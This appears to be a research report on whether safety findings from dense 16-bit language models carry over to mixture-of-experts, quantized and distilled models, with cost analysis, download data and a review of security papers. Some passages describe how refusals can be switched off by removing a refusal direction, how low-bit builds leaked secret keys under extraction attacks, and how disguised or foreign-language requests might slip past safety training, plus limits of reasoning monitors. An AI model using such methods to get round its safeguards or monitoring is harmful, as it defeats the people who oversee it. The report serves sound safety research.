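# Sparse, Quantized and Distilled Language Models: Which Safety Findings Still Hold

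## How sparse, quantized and distilled models work and why they are cheaper

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. A dense model uses every weight to produce every token. With tens or hundreds of billions of weights, this becomes expensive for a company answering millions of requests.

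Developers have three main ways to make language models cheaper. They can build a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, or sparse model, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. They can quantize a model by rounding its weights so that they can be stored in fewer bits. Or they can distil a model by training a second model, the student, on the outputs of the first, the teacher.

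Much of what researchers know about the safety of language models comes from experiments on dense models at full precision, usually 16 bits per weight. Many of the models people use are sparse, quantized or distilled. Whether a safety finding still holds for these models depends partly on how each technique changes the computation, which this section explains.

### The cost of one token

A chip has to do two things with each weight to produce a token. It fetches the weight from memory, and then it uses the weight in one multiplication and one addition. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time this takes in the simplest case, a dense model on a single chip with short prompts:

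time per token = max( p·N / B , 2·N·b / C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the chip's memory read speed, C its operations per second, and b the batch size (the number of requests it handles at once). The formula takes the larger of the two terms because the chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower job determines the total time.

When a chip serves a single user, it spends nearly all its time reading weights from memory rather than calculating with them. By Erdil's estimate, an H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, needs about 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory once. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits fills 16 GB, so reading it takes about 5 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic for each token of one request takes 16 billion operations. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that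 modern hardware offers hundreds of trillions of operations per second, so the calculation takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Providers get around this by batching, which lets one pass over the weights serve many requests. The cost per token falls until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, at a batch size of b = p·C/(2B). Beyond that point, a larger batch makes users wait longer without lowering the cost per token. Real services must also move data between chips and store a memory of each conversation (the KV cache), which grows with its length, so the formula gives only a lower bound on the cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes memory access as still the bottleneck in generating text when the Chinese developer served the model to the public.

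Quantization lowers p in this formula, and distillation makes a smaller N good enough. An MoE model has two values of N, one for the weights it computes with and one for the weights that must be stored.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a standard language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the weights. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router, a small learned layer that decides which of them process a given token. The token arrives as a vector x. The router computes a score for every expert, keeps the k highest, and turns those k scores into mixing weights. The chosen experts each process x, and the layer adds up their outputs:

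y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x), summed over the top k experts

E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) its mixing weight. The chip never runs the other experts at all.

The number of experts varies between models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts, and the router picks four. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Each MoE layer of DeepSeek's V3 has 256 routed experts, of which eight are active, and one shared expert that processes every token. V3 has 58 such layers, and the router chooses experts separately in each.

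The division of labour among experts emerges in training rather than being assigned by subject, and it depends partly on the need to spread tokens evenly. Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which wastes the rest. DeepSeek added a bias to each expert's score when choosing the top eight, lowering it after each training step if the expert had been overloaded and raising it if the expert had been underused. The bias affects only which experts receive a token, not how their outputs are weighted. In the first few layers of its later V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) replaced learned routing with a fixed formula that assigns experts from the token's identity number, regardless of what the sentence is about.

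*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, at 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion (5.5%) are active for any one token. At two operations per active parameter, R1 needs about 74 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 1,342 billion. Sparsity also reduces the computation needed for training. Zhao and colleagues put it at 250 billion operations per token for V3, against 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

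A sparse model must still store all of its experts, because the next token may need any of them. At 16 bits per weight, R1's weights take up 1,342 billion bytes, or about 1,250 GB in the binary units that *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) uses. Just storing them takes seventeen 80 GB chips.

What happens to memory traffic depends on how busy the service is. A single request touches only its own experts, but a batch of requests touches many different ones. If tokens spread evenly and independently over the experts, Erdil shows, the share of expert weights that the chips must read for a batch of b requests is

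1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where s is the number of experts divided by the number active. R1 has s = 32 for its routed experts, so one request reads 3% of their weights, 32 requests read 64%, and 100 requests read 96%. A person running an MoE model at home therefore saves mostly on memory traffic, and a large provider saves mostly on arithmetic. DeepSeek recovered some of the lost ground by spreading V3 over so many chips that each held a single expert per layer, but the smallest unit it used for generating text then had 320 of them. Sparse models are cheap per token for those who have the traffic to fill such a machine.

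The limited measurements available agree with the theory. Zhao and colleagues report that a PC with a suitable chip can run DeepSeek-V2 (236 billion weights, 21 billion active) at nearly 20 tokens per second, while dense models with around 70 billion weights run at fewer than 10. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) reports that, on one H100, OpenAI's smaller open model produced more tokens per second and used less energy per token than two dense models with 32 and 34 billion weights, though it took longer to produce the first token. Those dense models have more than 1.5 times as many total weights, so the gains cannot be attributed to sparsity alone.

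### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest point on a coarse grid:

w_q = s · round(w / s)

The scale s is the spacing of the grid. For each weight w, the computer stores the whole number round(w/s) and multiplies it by s when it needs the weight. Four bits can encode sixteen whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. With s = 0.1, for example, the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.70 and 0.04 are stored as 1, −3, 7 and 0, and the model then computes with 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 0. Rounding changes each of these weights by no more than half the spacing.

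If the same group also contains a weight of 7.0, the grid has to stretch to reach it, so s becomes 1.0, and 0.12, −0.31 and 0.04 all round to zero. Quantizers therefore split the weights into small groups and give each group its own scale. Some also store an offset, which lets the grid be centred away from zero.

The scales and offsets also take up space, so a "4-bit" model needs more than four bits per weight. To get the total per weight, *MXCode* (2026) divides the bits of the shared scale by the group size and adds the result to the bits of each stored number. Offsets count the same way.

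| Format | Shared by each group | Group size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 8-bit scale | 32 | 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 |
| NVFP4 (Nvidia's variant) | 8-bit scale | 16 | 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 |
| Whole numbers with offset | 16-bit scale, 16-bit offset | 64 | 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 |
| Whole numbers with offset | 16-bit scale, 16-bit offset | 32 | 4 + 32/32 = 5 |

MXFP4, an industry standard, stores weights as unevenly spaced numbers. *CertiSum* (2026) lists these as 0 and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and describes the scale as a power of two that depends on the largest weight in the group. The largest number is only 12 times the smallest nonzero one, as *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) notes, so the numbers would be of little use without the shared scale, which lets one group hold weights around 0.001 and another hold weights around 1. Recent Nvidia and AMD chips multiply in this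 format directly, which saves computing time as well as memory.

Developers rarely quantize everything. OpenAI put only the expert weights of gpt-oss-120b into MXFP4. These roughly 114.7 billion weights take 60.9 GB at 4.25 bits each, and the other 2.1 billion take 4.2 GB if they stay at 16 bits. The total of 65 GB matches the size of the published file and fits on one 80 GB chip. The whole model at 16 bits would need 234 GB. The saving is similar for a dense model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of the version with 31 billion weights as 64.0 GB before quantization and 19.2 GB after.

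Two formats in the table both use 4.5 bits per weight but produce different weights because their grids differ. Even on the same grid, conversion tools can choose different scales. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, converted the small chat model Qwen2.5-3B in several ways and measured how much probability each copy gave to the original model's harmless replies. Plain rounding at 4.5 bits made each token about 13% less likely on average. The drop was about 8% at the same size with AWQ, a method that adjusts the scales to protect the weights with most influence on the output. It was about 23% with MXFP4 and almost nothing with 8-bit rounding. "The 4-bit version" of a model can therefore mean any of several different copies. Below, a "build" is one converted copy, defined by its format, its bit width and the tool that made it.

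The timing of the rounding also matters. Post-training quantization rounds a model after it is finished, so the model has not been trained to handle the resulting error. Kaya observes that a third party often does this with a single command.

The alternative is quantization-aware training, which lets the model adapt to rounding. The computer keeps a precise master copy of the weights but runs the model on rounded ones. Rounding has no useful slope for training to follow, so the computer calculates each correction as if the rounding were not there and applies it to the master copy. Over many steps the model settles on weights that work well after rounding. Google DeepMind made its quantized Gemma 4 models this way. OpenAI kept the expert weights of gpt-oss in MXFP4 during post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason, follow instructions and refuse. DeepSeek also used quantization-aware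 training for the experts of V4. During reinforcement learning, V4 generated text using the real 4-bit weights so that its behaviour would match that of the deployed service.

Developers can also use low precision from the start of training. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, after trials on two smaller models in which the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Four-bit training now comes close too. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports a loss of 3.3350 for a model with the architecture of gpt-oss-20b, compared with 3.3283 at 16 bits.

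Whether a model's weights are rounded during or after training may matter more for safety testing than the number of bits. A copy rounded after training has an original that the developer probably tested and that anyone can compare it with. A model that learned to refuse with its weights already rounded has no higher-precision original, but its developer can test the same weights that people will use.

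### Distillation

The simplest kind of distillation uses nothing but text. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers as it would on any other text, minimising

L = −Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the prompt, y_t is token t of the teacher's answer, y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and p_S is the probability the student gives. Anyone who can query the teacher can do this, whether or not they have its weights.

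DeepSeek used text from teacher models to give V3 some of R1's reasoning ability. R1's raw answers were accurate but long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking, so the company trained intermediate models for each subject to produce cleaner answers. V3 is as large as R1, which shows that distillation can transfer an ability between models without producing a smaller one.

A richer method matches the teacher's probabilities. At each position the teacher assigns a probability to every token v in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and the text records only the one it happened to produce. If it gave 60% to one word and 35% to another, the student never learns about the second. Training on the full distribution fixes that by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

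L = Σ_t KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v) · log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. This form of distillation requires the teacher's internal numbers, and normally the teacher and student must share a vocabulary, so it is mostly used by developers who own the teacher or can download it.

Both methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote. Once deployed, the student has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, which it never saw in training. In on-policy distillation the student therefore writes the answers, and the teacher scores them token by token. DeepSeek used this method to merge more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, into V4. The loss is a weighted sum over the teachers:

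L = Σ_i w_i · KL(p_S ‖ p_Ti)

This KL term reverses the order of the teacher and student, which changes what the student learns. Suppose the teacher gives 49% each to two continuations and 2% to a third, while the student gives 98% to the first and 1% to each of the others. The first version of the loss is 1.58, mostly because the student gives the second continuation so little probability. The reversed version is only 0.63, since nearly everything the student writes is something the teacher would also write. A student trained on the reversed loss can therefore keep one of the teacher's behaviors and drop another with a smaller penalty.

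A distilled student takes less compute and memory to serve only because it is smaller than its teacher. At 16 bits per weight, a dense student with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB of memory and 16 billion operations per token, while R1 needs 1,342 GB and 74 billion operations.

### All three in one product

A developer can use all of these methods at once, as in V4. The larger version, V4-Pro, is an MoE model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Its experts went through quantization-aware training in MXFP4, and its final training stage was on-policy distillation. A user who downloads it can round its weights again. If such a model behaves differently from a dense 16-bit model in a safety test, that comparison alone doesn't show which change is responsible. Experiments that vary one thing at a time are more useful for finding the cause than comparisons between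 finished products.

### Terms from safety research

Refusal means declining to carry out a harmful request. Developers train models to refuse, and researchers usually measure refusal as the share of harmful requests a model declines. They often also measure the share of harmless requests it declines.

Several other terms concern activations, the vectors that the network computes on its way to each token. A refusal direction is a direction in the space of activations that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Researchers typically find it by averaging the activations over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. In many dense models, removing this one component from the activations switches off most refusals. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that reads some property from the activations, for example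 whether the model is producing a statement it represents as false. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that people can interpret the features one by one. (The word "sparse" there has nothing to do with sparse models.)

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow harmful task. The standard example is a model that trains on code with hidden security flaws and then gives malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while leaving the rest intact.

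A finding transfers if it holds, with a similar size and the same sign, on a model with a different architecture, precision or training origin. Suppose a probe catches 95% of false statements in a dense model. If it catches 93% in a 4-bit build, the finding has transferred. If it catches 60%, the finding has not transferred, even though the probe may still beat chance, because anyone relying on the original figure would be badly misled.

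## What is released, what is used and what safety research tests

Whether safety findings transfer would matter little if nearly everyone still used dense 16-bit models. Download records and developers' documentation show how far models with public weights have moved from that. There is less evidence on which models researchers test, and the most useful source is a survey of security papers.

### Downloads of open models

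Developers distribute most open-weight models through Hugging Face, a website that hosts the files. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the site's internal logs to trace downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

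The site's records often omit how a model works, so the researchers hired annotators to read the documentation of each week's 200 most downloaded models. These 2,875 models account for 49.6% of downloads. In this sample, quantized models made up 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in the first eight months of 2025. MoE models made up only 1.6% in 2025. Compared with all earlier years combined, the 2025 share is 5.3 times as high for quantized models and 7.2 times as high for MoE models.

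Both percentages are too low for language models, because the sample also contains image generators and embedding models (which turn text or pictures into vectors, mostly for search). Text generators made up 20.3% of the 2025 downloads. If all the MoE downloads were of text generators, which is likely, MoE models made up about 8% of text-generator downloads. The same calculation gives 60% for quantized models, but that is an upper limit, since people quantize image generators too.

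Groups other than the original developers do much of the quantizing. Three groups that repackage other developers' models, often with fewer bits per weight, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Two of the ten most downloaded models created in the last year of the data were 4-bit versions of very small dense chat models, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion. The most downloaded was DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights.

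That contrast also appears in the averages. The mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A small share of very large models can cause this. If 3% of downloads were of a model the size of R1, they would add 20 billion weights to the mean. The sizes are partly estimates. Hugging Face lists a parameter count for only 23.6% of the models, and Longpre and colleagues inferred most of the rest from file size, which is less reliable for quantized files because they use fewer bytes per weight.

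Distillation shows no rise in these data, although many developers report using it. The labelling rules probably hide much of its use. For a model derived from another, annotators recorded only the training methods used in the derivation, so a quantized copy of a distilled model counts only as quantized. A developer may also describe training on a teacher's text simply as fine-tuning. Some distilled models are popular. Lambert and Brand list 24.7 million downloads by May 2026 for a 32-billion-weight student of R1 that DeepSeek built on a Qwen model, compared with 24.8 million for R1 itself.

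### Language models by size

Lambert and Brand's own study is narrower and more useful here. It tracked downloads of about 1,500 of the main language models released since ChatGPT, from November 2023 to March 2026. It excluded embedding models and image generators. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about 75% of downloads, and the most popular size class, 7–9 billion, accounted for 33.8%.

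They sort MoE models by total parameters and leave a finer analysis of sparsity to future work. R1 therefore falls in their largest class, above 250 billion, but would be in the 10–50 billion class if sorted by active parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is in the 10–50 billion class, though it uses fewer than 4 billion parameters for each token.

Their lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class, as of 23 May 2026, do allow a rough count by architecture:

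| Total weights | Models listed | Of which MoE | Downloads (millions) | MoE share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion (three classes) | 30 | 0 | 1,793 | 0% |
| 10–50 billion | 10 | 2 | 276 | 32% |
| 50–100 billion | 10 | 1 | 87 | 18% |
| 100–250 billion | 10 | 8 | 78 | 87% |
| Over 250 billion | 10 | 8 | 119 | 79% |

Among popular models, the small ones are all dense and the very large ones are nearly all sparse. The main exceptions among the very large models are older: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights and two versions of Mistral Large from 2024. MoE models account for 11% of downloads across all 70 models, but this figure is only indicative because the sample includes ten models from each class, regardless of the class's popularity.

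A later Hugging Face study found an even more lopsided split by size, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial press. Among models of known size, those under 1 billion weights account for 83% of the site's all-time downloads and those over 100 billion for 1%. This doesn't contradict Lambert and Brand, because the later study covers every kind of model on the site, including the small embedding models that older software downloads repeatedly.

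Downloads are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so automated software tests that fetch a small model many times a day inflate its total. But a cloud company can download a large model once and serve millions of people with it. Hugging Face (2026) reports that small models lead in downloads partly because developers release many more of them. Among the ten leading models in each size range, the typical model with 1–9 billion weights gets only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with more than 100 billion.

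The number of tokens a model produces is a closer measure of actual use. Lambert and Brand obtained these figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many model providers. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 produced up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens there in June 2025. By January 2026 DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, but the Chinese company Xiaomi had 27.2%. Xiaomi's MoE model MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights, was then about a month old. The share of Meta's mostly dense Llama models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

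Those shares count only the ten busiest open models each month, so the zero means that no Llama model made the list. Longpre and colleagues also considered using OpenRouter but decided against it, because its users are a limited group and its traffic leans towards models that are hard to get elsewhere. Even so, sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between downloads and tokens. People who run open models on their own computers seem mostly to choose small dense ones, often in 4 bits, while those who use them through a hosted service mostly get large sparse ones.

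All of this concerns open models. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's products and interfaces, account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

### What developers disclose

Developers of open models usually publish total and active parameter counts, and anyone can check the numerical precision in the model files. Mistral's Mixtral, released in December 2023, was the first widely used open MoE language model. It activates more than a quarter of its weights for each token, while recent MoE models activate 3–5%.

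| Model | Released | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share | Expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 | 12.9 | 27.6% | 16-bit |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% | 8-bit |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 | 22 | 9.4% | 16-bit |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% | 4-bit in K2 Thinking |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 116.8 | 5.1 | 4.4% | 4-bit |
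| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 | 13 | 4.6% | 4-bit |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% | 4-bit |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% | 4-bit |

Most of the fall in the share of weights used per token had happened by the middle of 2025, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released *Kimi K2* (2025). Since then the share has stayed in roughly the same range while the models have grown. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, released in February 2026, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights per token, or 4.3%. Nvidia's earlier Nemotron models included a dense one with 340 billion weights, but the company switched to a mixture-of-experts design for Nemotron 3, whose Ultra version has 561 billion weights in total.

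A model that uses a small share of its weights can still do a lot of computation for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, eight times as many as Mixtral and more than a dense model with 70 billion weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, the router picks 16 of 896 experts in each layer, or 1.8%. The share of weights that are active is twice that because some parts of the network process every token.

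According to the card, each expert takes in vectors of 3,584 numbers and has an inner width of 3,072. With the usual three weight matrices, each expert has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 33 million, weights. K3 has 92 MoE layers with 896 experts each, so its experts hold 2.72 trillion weights, which is 97% of the model. The 16 experts used for each token in each layer hold 48.6 billion weights in total. The other 55 billion active weights belong to attention, the two shared experts in each layer and other components that don't depend on the router. These 55 billion weights form a dense part that is larger than most of the dense models people download.

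The precision of released weights has fallen along with the active share. Moonshot AI stored the experts of K2 Thinking, its November 2025 reasoning model, as 4-bit integers. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that heavy compression can degrade a model that reasons in many steps, and reported that Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training to prevent this. For K3, the company started that training at supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, and also reduced the activations to 8 bits. The model card presents the 4-bit version as native.

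DeepSeek publishes a base version of each V4 model, which has not been through post-training, and a finished version. It lists the base versions as mostly 8-bit and the finished ones as having 4-bit experts. Researchers who compare the two to see how post-training changed the model's behaviour are therefore also comparing two precisions, and some of the difference they find may come from the precision.

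Other companies then convert these models again. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models above 100 billion weights that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models they had fine-tuned, quantized, converted to another format or adapted to particular hardware. The chip maker AMD uploaded many converted copies of very large models but no original model of that size.

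Distillation has become a common last step in building large open models. V4 uses on-policy distillation from several specialist teachers, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds versions of this method in the reports on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. Xiaomi's version can mix the teachers' scores with rewards for correct results. According to a third party's *Kimi K3* research notes, Moonshot AI trained nine specialist models by reinforcement learning and then merged them into one student.

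Developers use this method to pass on safety behaviour as well as skills. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with 250 billion weights, sorts what the teachers provide into three families: reasoning; agents and tools; and a third that includes safety, abstention, instruction following and human preference. Each training example goes to exactly one teacher, and the only objective at this stage is to match that teacher. How such a model handles a harmful request therefore depends partly on which teacher scored similar examples during its training.

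Developers of closed models disclose far less. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the total or active size of their closed models, or the precision at which they serve them. Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as sparse MoE models and said it distilled the smaller ones, but gave no parameter counts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far most of the AI that people use differs from the dense 16-bit models in the research literature. Even when a model's weights are published, outsiders cannot tell from them what a hosted service runs.

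### Which models security and safety papers test

In *Chasing Shadows* (2026), Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 in which a language model was essential to the method. They included every such paper they found at eight leading conferences, four in computer security and four in software engineering. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine methodological problems, with two reading each paper independently and then discussing their disagreements.

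The most common problem was that papers did not identify the exact model used. It affected 53 papers throughout and another nine in part, and none of the 62 discussed it. The standard is strict, since a paper can fail by omitting the date of a model version, the identifier of an uploaded file or the quantization level. Many of these papers presumably name a model family and size, which is enough for some purposes but not for telling whether a result came from a 16-bit model or a 4-bit build.

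The team repeated a published experiment on detecting hateful posts to find out how much the missing details matter. The original paper had identified the model only as "GPT-4". Three versions of GPT-4 caught 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts. Someone reproducing the study with the wrong version could have concluded that the method failed.

In a second test, three small, dense open models (CodeLlama 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) each received a secret key with an order not to reveal it, then faced 1,000 attempts to extract it across 16 types of attack. Builds at 2 and 3 bits appeared more vulnerable than those at higher precision, and builds from two different sources gave different results. Because the models were all small and dense, the experiment shows that the build can matter, but not how much it matters for a large MoE model.

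Another of the nine problems was generalising from the models tested to others, often larger ones, without checking. Evertz and colleagues found this in 34 of the 72 papers. It was present throughout 14, in part of 19 and probably in one. Five of the 34 acknowledged it. The count covers only papers with unsupported claims, so it would exclude a paper that tested a 7-billion-parameter model and drew conclusions only about that model.

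The survey is limited as evidence about safety research. Only 38 of the papers study the security or safety of language models; the others use them as tools, for instance to find bugs in software. The safety papers had about an average number of problems, so there is no sign that safety researchers are unusually careless or careful. Most work on alignment and interpretability appears elsewhere, at machine-learning conferences or as preprints, and its authors may have different habits. The reviewers also didn't label architectures, so the survey can't be used to count the papers that tested an MoE model. Among papers that used open weights, the share can't have been large, because the survey period ended a month before DeepSeek released R1 and most of the popular open models until then were dense.

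### Are small dense models good enough?

Evertz and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to extrapolate from small open models to large proprietary ones, because attacks and defences depend on how a specific model behaves. The usage figures support this argument, since models like V4-Pro and Kimi K3 produce many of the tokens on hosted services. These models differ from a dense 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits in size, architecture, precision and training. On this view, safety research that never tests a frontier model is mostly about systems that matter little.

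The download data are a good reason to reject the stronger version of that claim. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 152 million downloads by May 2026, and even if most of them were automated requests, many people run it. A study of how easily it gives dangerous advice is therefore a study of a deployed system, and whether the findings transfer matters only if they are generalised to other systems. Users of such models are also more exposed in one respect, because nobody filters requests or monitors for abuse. However, those users often run a 4-bit build from a third party, which a test of the original 16-bit weights doesn't cover.

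Small open models also allow experiments that outsiders cannot run on closed models. A researcher can read the activations, edit the weights and produce two copies that differ in a single respect.

Open frontier models only partly solve the problem. Kimi K3 comes close to the closed models of mid-2026 on several benchmarks. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it scored 67.5, compared with 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But at 4.25 bits per weight, its files take up nearly 1,500 GB, so a laboratory would need nineteen 80 GB chips just to hold them. Few academic groups have that many. They can pay to use a hosted copy, but then they lose the access to activations and the control over the build that made open weights attractive.

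Cost is a weaker reason to test only dense models. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b to run in 16 GB of memory, about what an 8-billion-parameter dense model needs at 16 bits. It is also the most downloaded model in its size class, with 68.3 million downloads. Lambert and Brand identify another small MoE model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the clearest breakout of its series. A paper that already tests Llama 3.1 8B could add either model at little extra expense.

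If a finding holds on both Llama and gpt-oss-20b, that is good evidence that it is fairly general, because the models differ in architecture, precision and training. If it holds only on Llama, researchers need a more controlled comparison to find the cause.

Safety papers probably shouldn't try to keep up with the newest models. Hugging Face puts the average period of active interest in an open model at about six weeks, much less than it takes to write and publish a study. Papers can cover the types of model that people use, which change more slowly. A small dense model in a popular 4-bit build, an MoE model with 4-bit experts and a distilled student would together represent most of what the download and token figures show.

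## Theoretical reasons a safety finding might not carry over

Many safety methods depend on assumptions about dense, full-precision models that seemed too obvious to state when researchers developed the methods. Four of these assumptions may not hold for an MoE model, a 4-bit build or a distilled student.

| Assumption | Methods that depend on it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight takes part in every answer | Safety fine-tuning, testing on a sample of prompts | Mixture-of-experts routing |
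| Small weight changes persist | Unlearning, light safety fine-tuning | Quantization after training |
| A model's behaviour comes from its own training data | Filtering and auditing that data | Distillation |
| Long reasoning has to pass through readable text | Monitoring of written reasoning | Designs that reason in activations |

### Experts that safety training may miss

When a dense model is trained to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, each training step adjusts nearly every weight. In an MoE model, the step changes an expert only if the router sent it at least one token of the example. Some experts may therefore process few harmful requests during safety training. A request in another language, or one disguised as computer code, might then reach experts that this training barely changed.

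Testing has a similar gap. gpt-oss-120b activates four of 128 experts in each layer, which allows about 10.7 million combinations per layer. No set of test prompts can cover more than a small fraction of them.

A combination of experts that never came up in testing is less worrying than it sounds, because the layer adds up the experts' outputs, and each expert was probably used in testing at some point. Load balancing also spreads tokens across all the experts. The components that process every token, such as attention and shared experts, hold more than half of Kimi K3's active weights. If a model learns refusal mostly in those components, routing hardly matters, but only experiments can show whether models learn refusal there.

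### Superposition

Researchers who read a model's activations usually assume that each feature, such as "this text is about chemistry", corresponds to a direction in activation space. A space with m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to one another. Language models appear to represent many more features by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. In a plane, for example, three features can point 120 degrees apart. Activating one at strength 1 then gives a false reading of −0.5 along each of the other two. These errors matter little as long as few features are active at once.

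Overlapping features complicate safety work. A probe for deception also partly detects features that overlap with deception, and deleting a refusal direction disturbs other features. If MoE models had less superposition, both methods might work better on them than on dense models.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, looked for this effect in toy networks. Each input was a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. In the MoE versions, k of E experts each made a reconstruction, and the network took a weighted sum of these. Chaudhari et al. call k/E, the ratio of active experts to total experts, "network sparsity". A sparser network has a lower ratio.

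Their main comparison used 100 features. They gave a dense network 20 dimensions and split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts in the MoE networks. They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension:

(1/k) · Σ_e p_e · ‖W_e‖² / m

W_e is the weight matrix of expert e, ‖W_e‖² is the sum of its squared entries, m is the expert's number of dimensions, and p_e is how much the router uses the expert. A fully represented feature adds about 1 to ‖W_e‖², so a score above 1 means there are more features than dimensions. The dense network had the highest score, and the score fell towards 1 as the number of experts rose. Features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other, so each expert has fewer features to keep separate.

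However, this comparison doesn't test network sparsity, because the three MoE networks activated nearly the same share of their experts (1/4, 2/10 and 5/20) and differed in the total number. The evidence about sparsity comes from much smaller networks, with two or three features and one active expert out of at most three. In those networks, experts represented features more separately as the active share fell. But each added expert also added weights, so the extra capacity could explain part of the effect.

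The measure is also ambiguous because Chaudhari and colleagues describe p_e both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average mixing weight. Dividing by k is correct for the probabilities, which add up to k. But the mixing weights already add up to 1, so dividing them by k would make two of the MoE networks look better than they are. The four-expert network has k = 1, so its advantage over the dense network holds under either definition.

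However, the dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately than the MoE networks at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. It did so by representing more features, while the MoE networks mostly represented only about one per dimension. This matters for safety because a probe can't find a feature that the network has dropped.

Some experts also specialised. In networks with 100 features and ten experts, an expert that cleanly represented one feature handled about 10% of all inputs, but 67% of the inputs in which only that feature was active. Nearly half of the experts represented no feature cleanly. If large models have similarly specialised experts for dangerous subjects, the router's choices would reveal something about what a user is asking for, and much of the refusal behaviour might depend on a few experts. That would help both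 people who monitor the model and people who want to remove its safeguards.

Results from toy networks can't establish what happens in a model like V4-Pro. The toy networks have one layer and no attention, their features occur independently, and they copy an input rather than predict the next token. Perhaps the most important difference is that the chosen experts in a language model all add their outputs to one shared vector, where features from different experts can overlap again. Chaudhari and colleagues measured interference inside each expert, but probes and refusal directions usually work on the shared vector.

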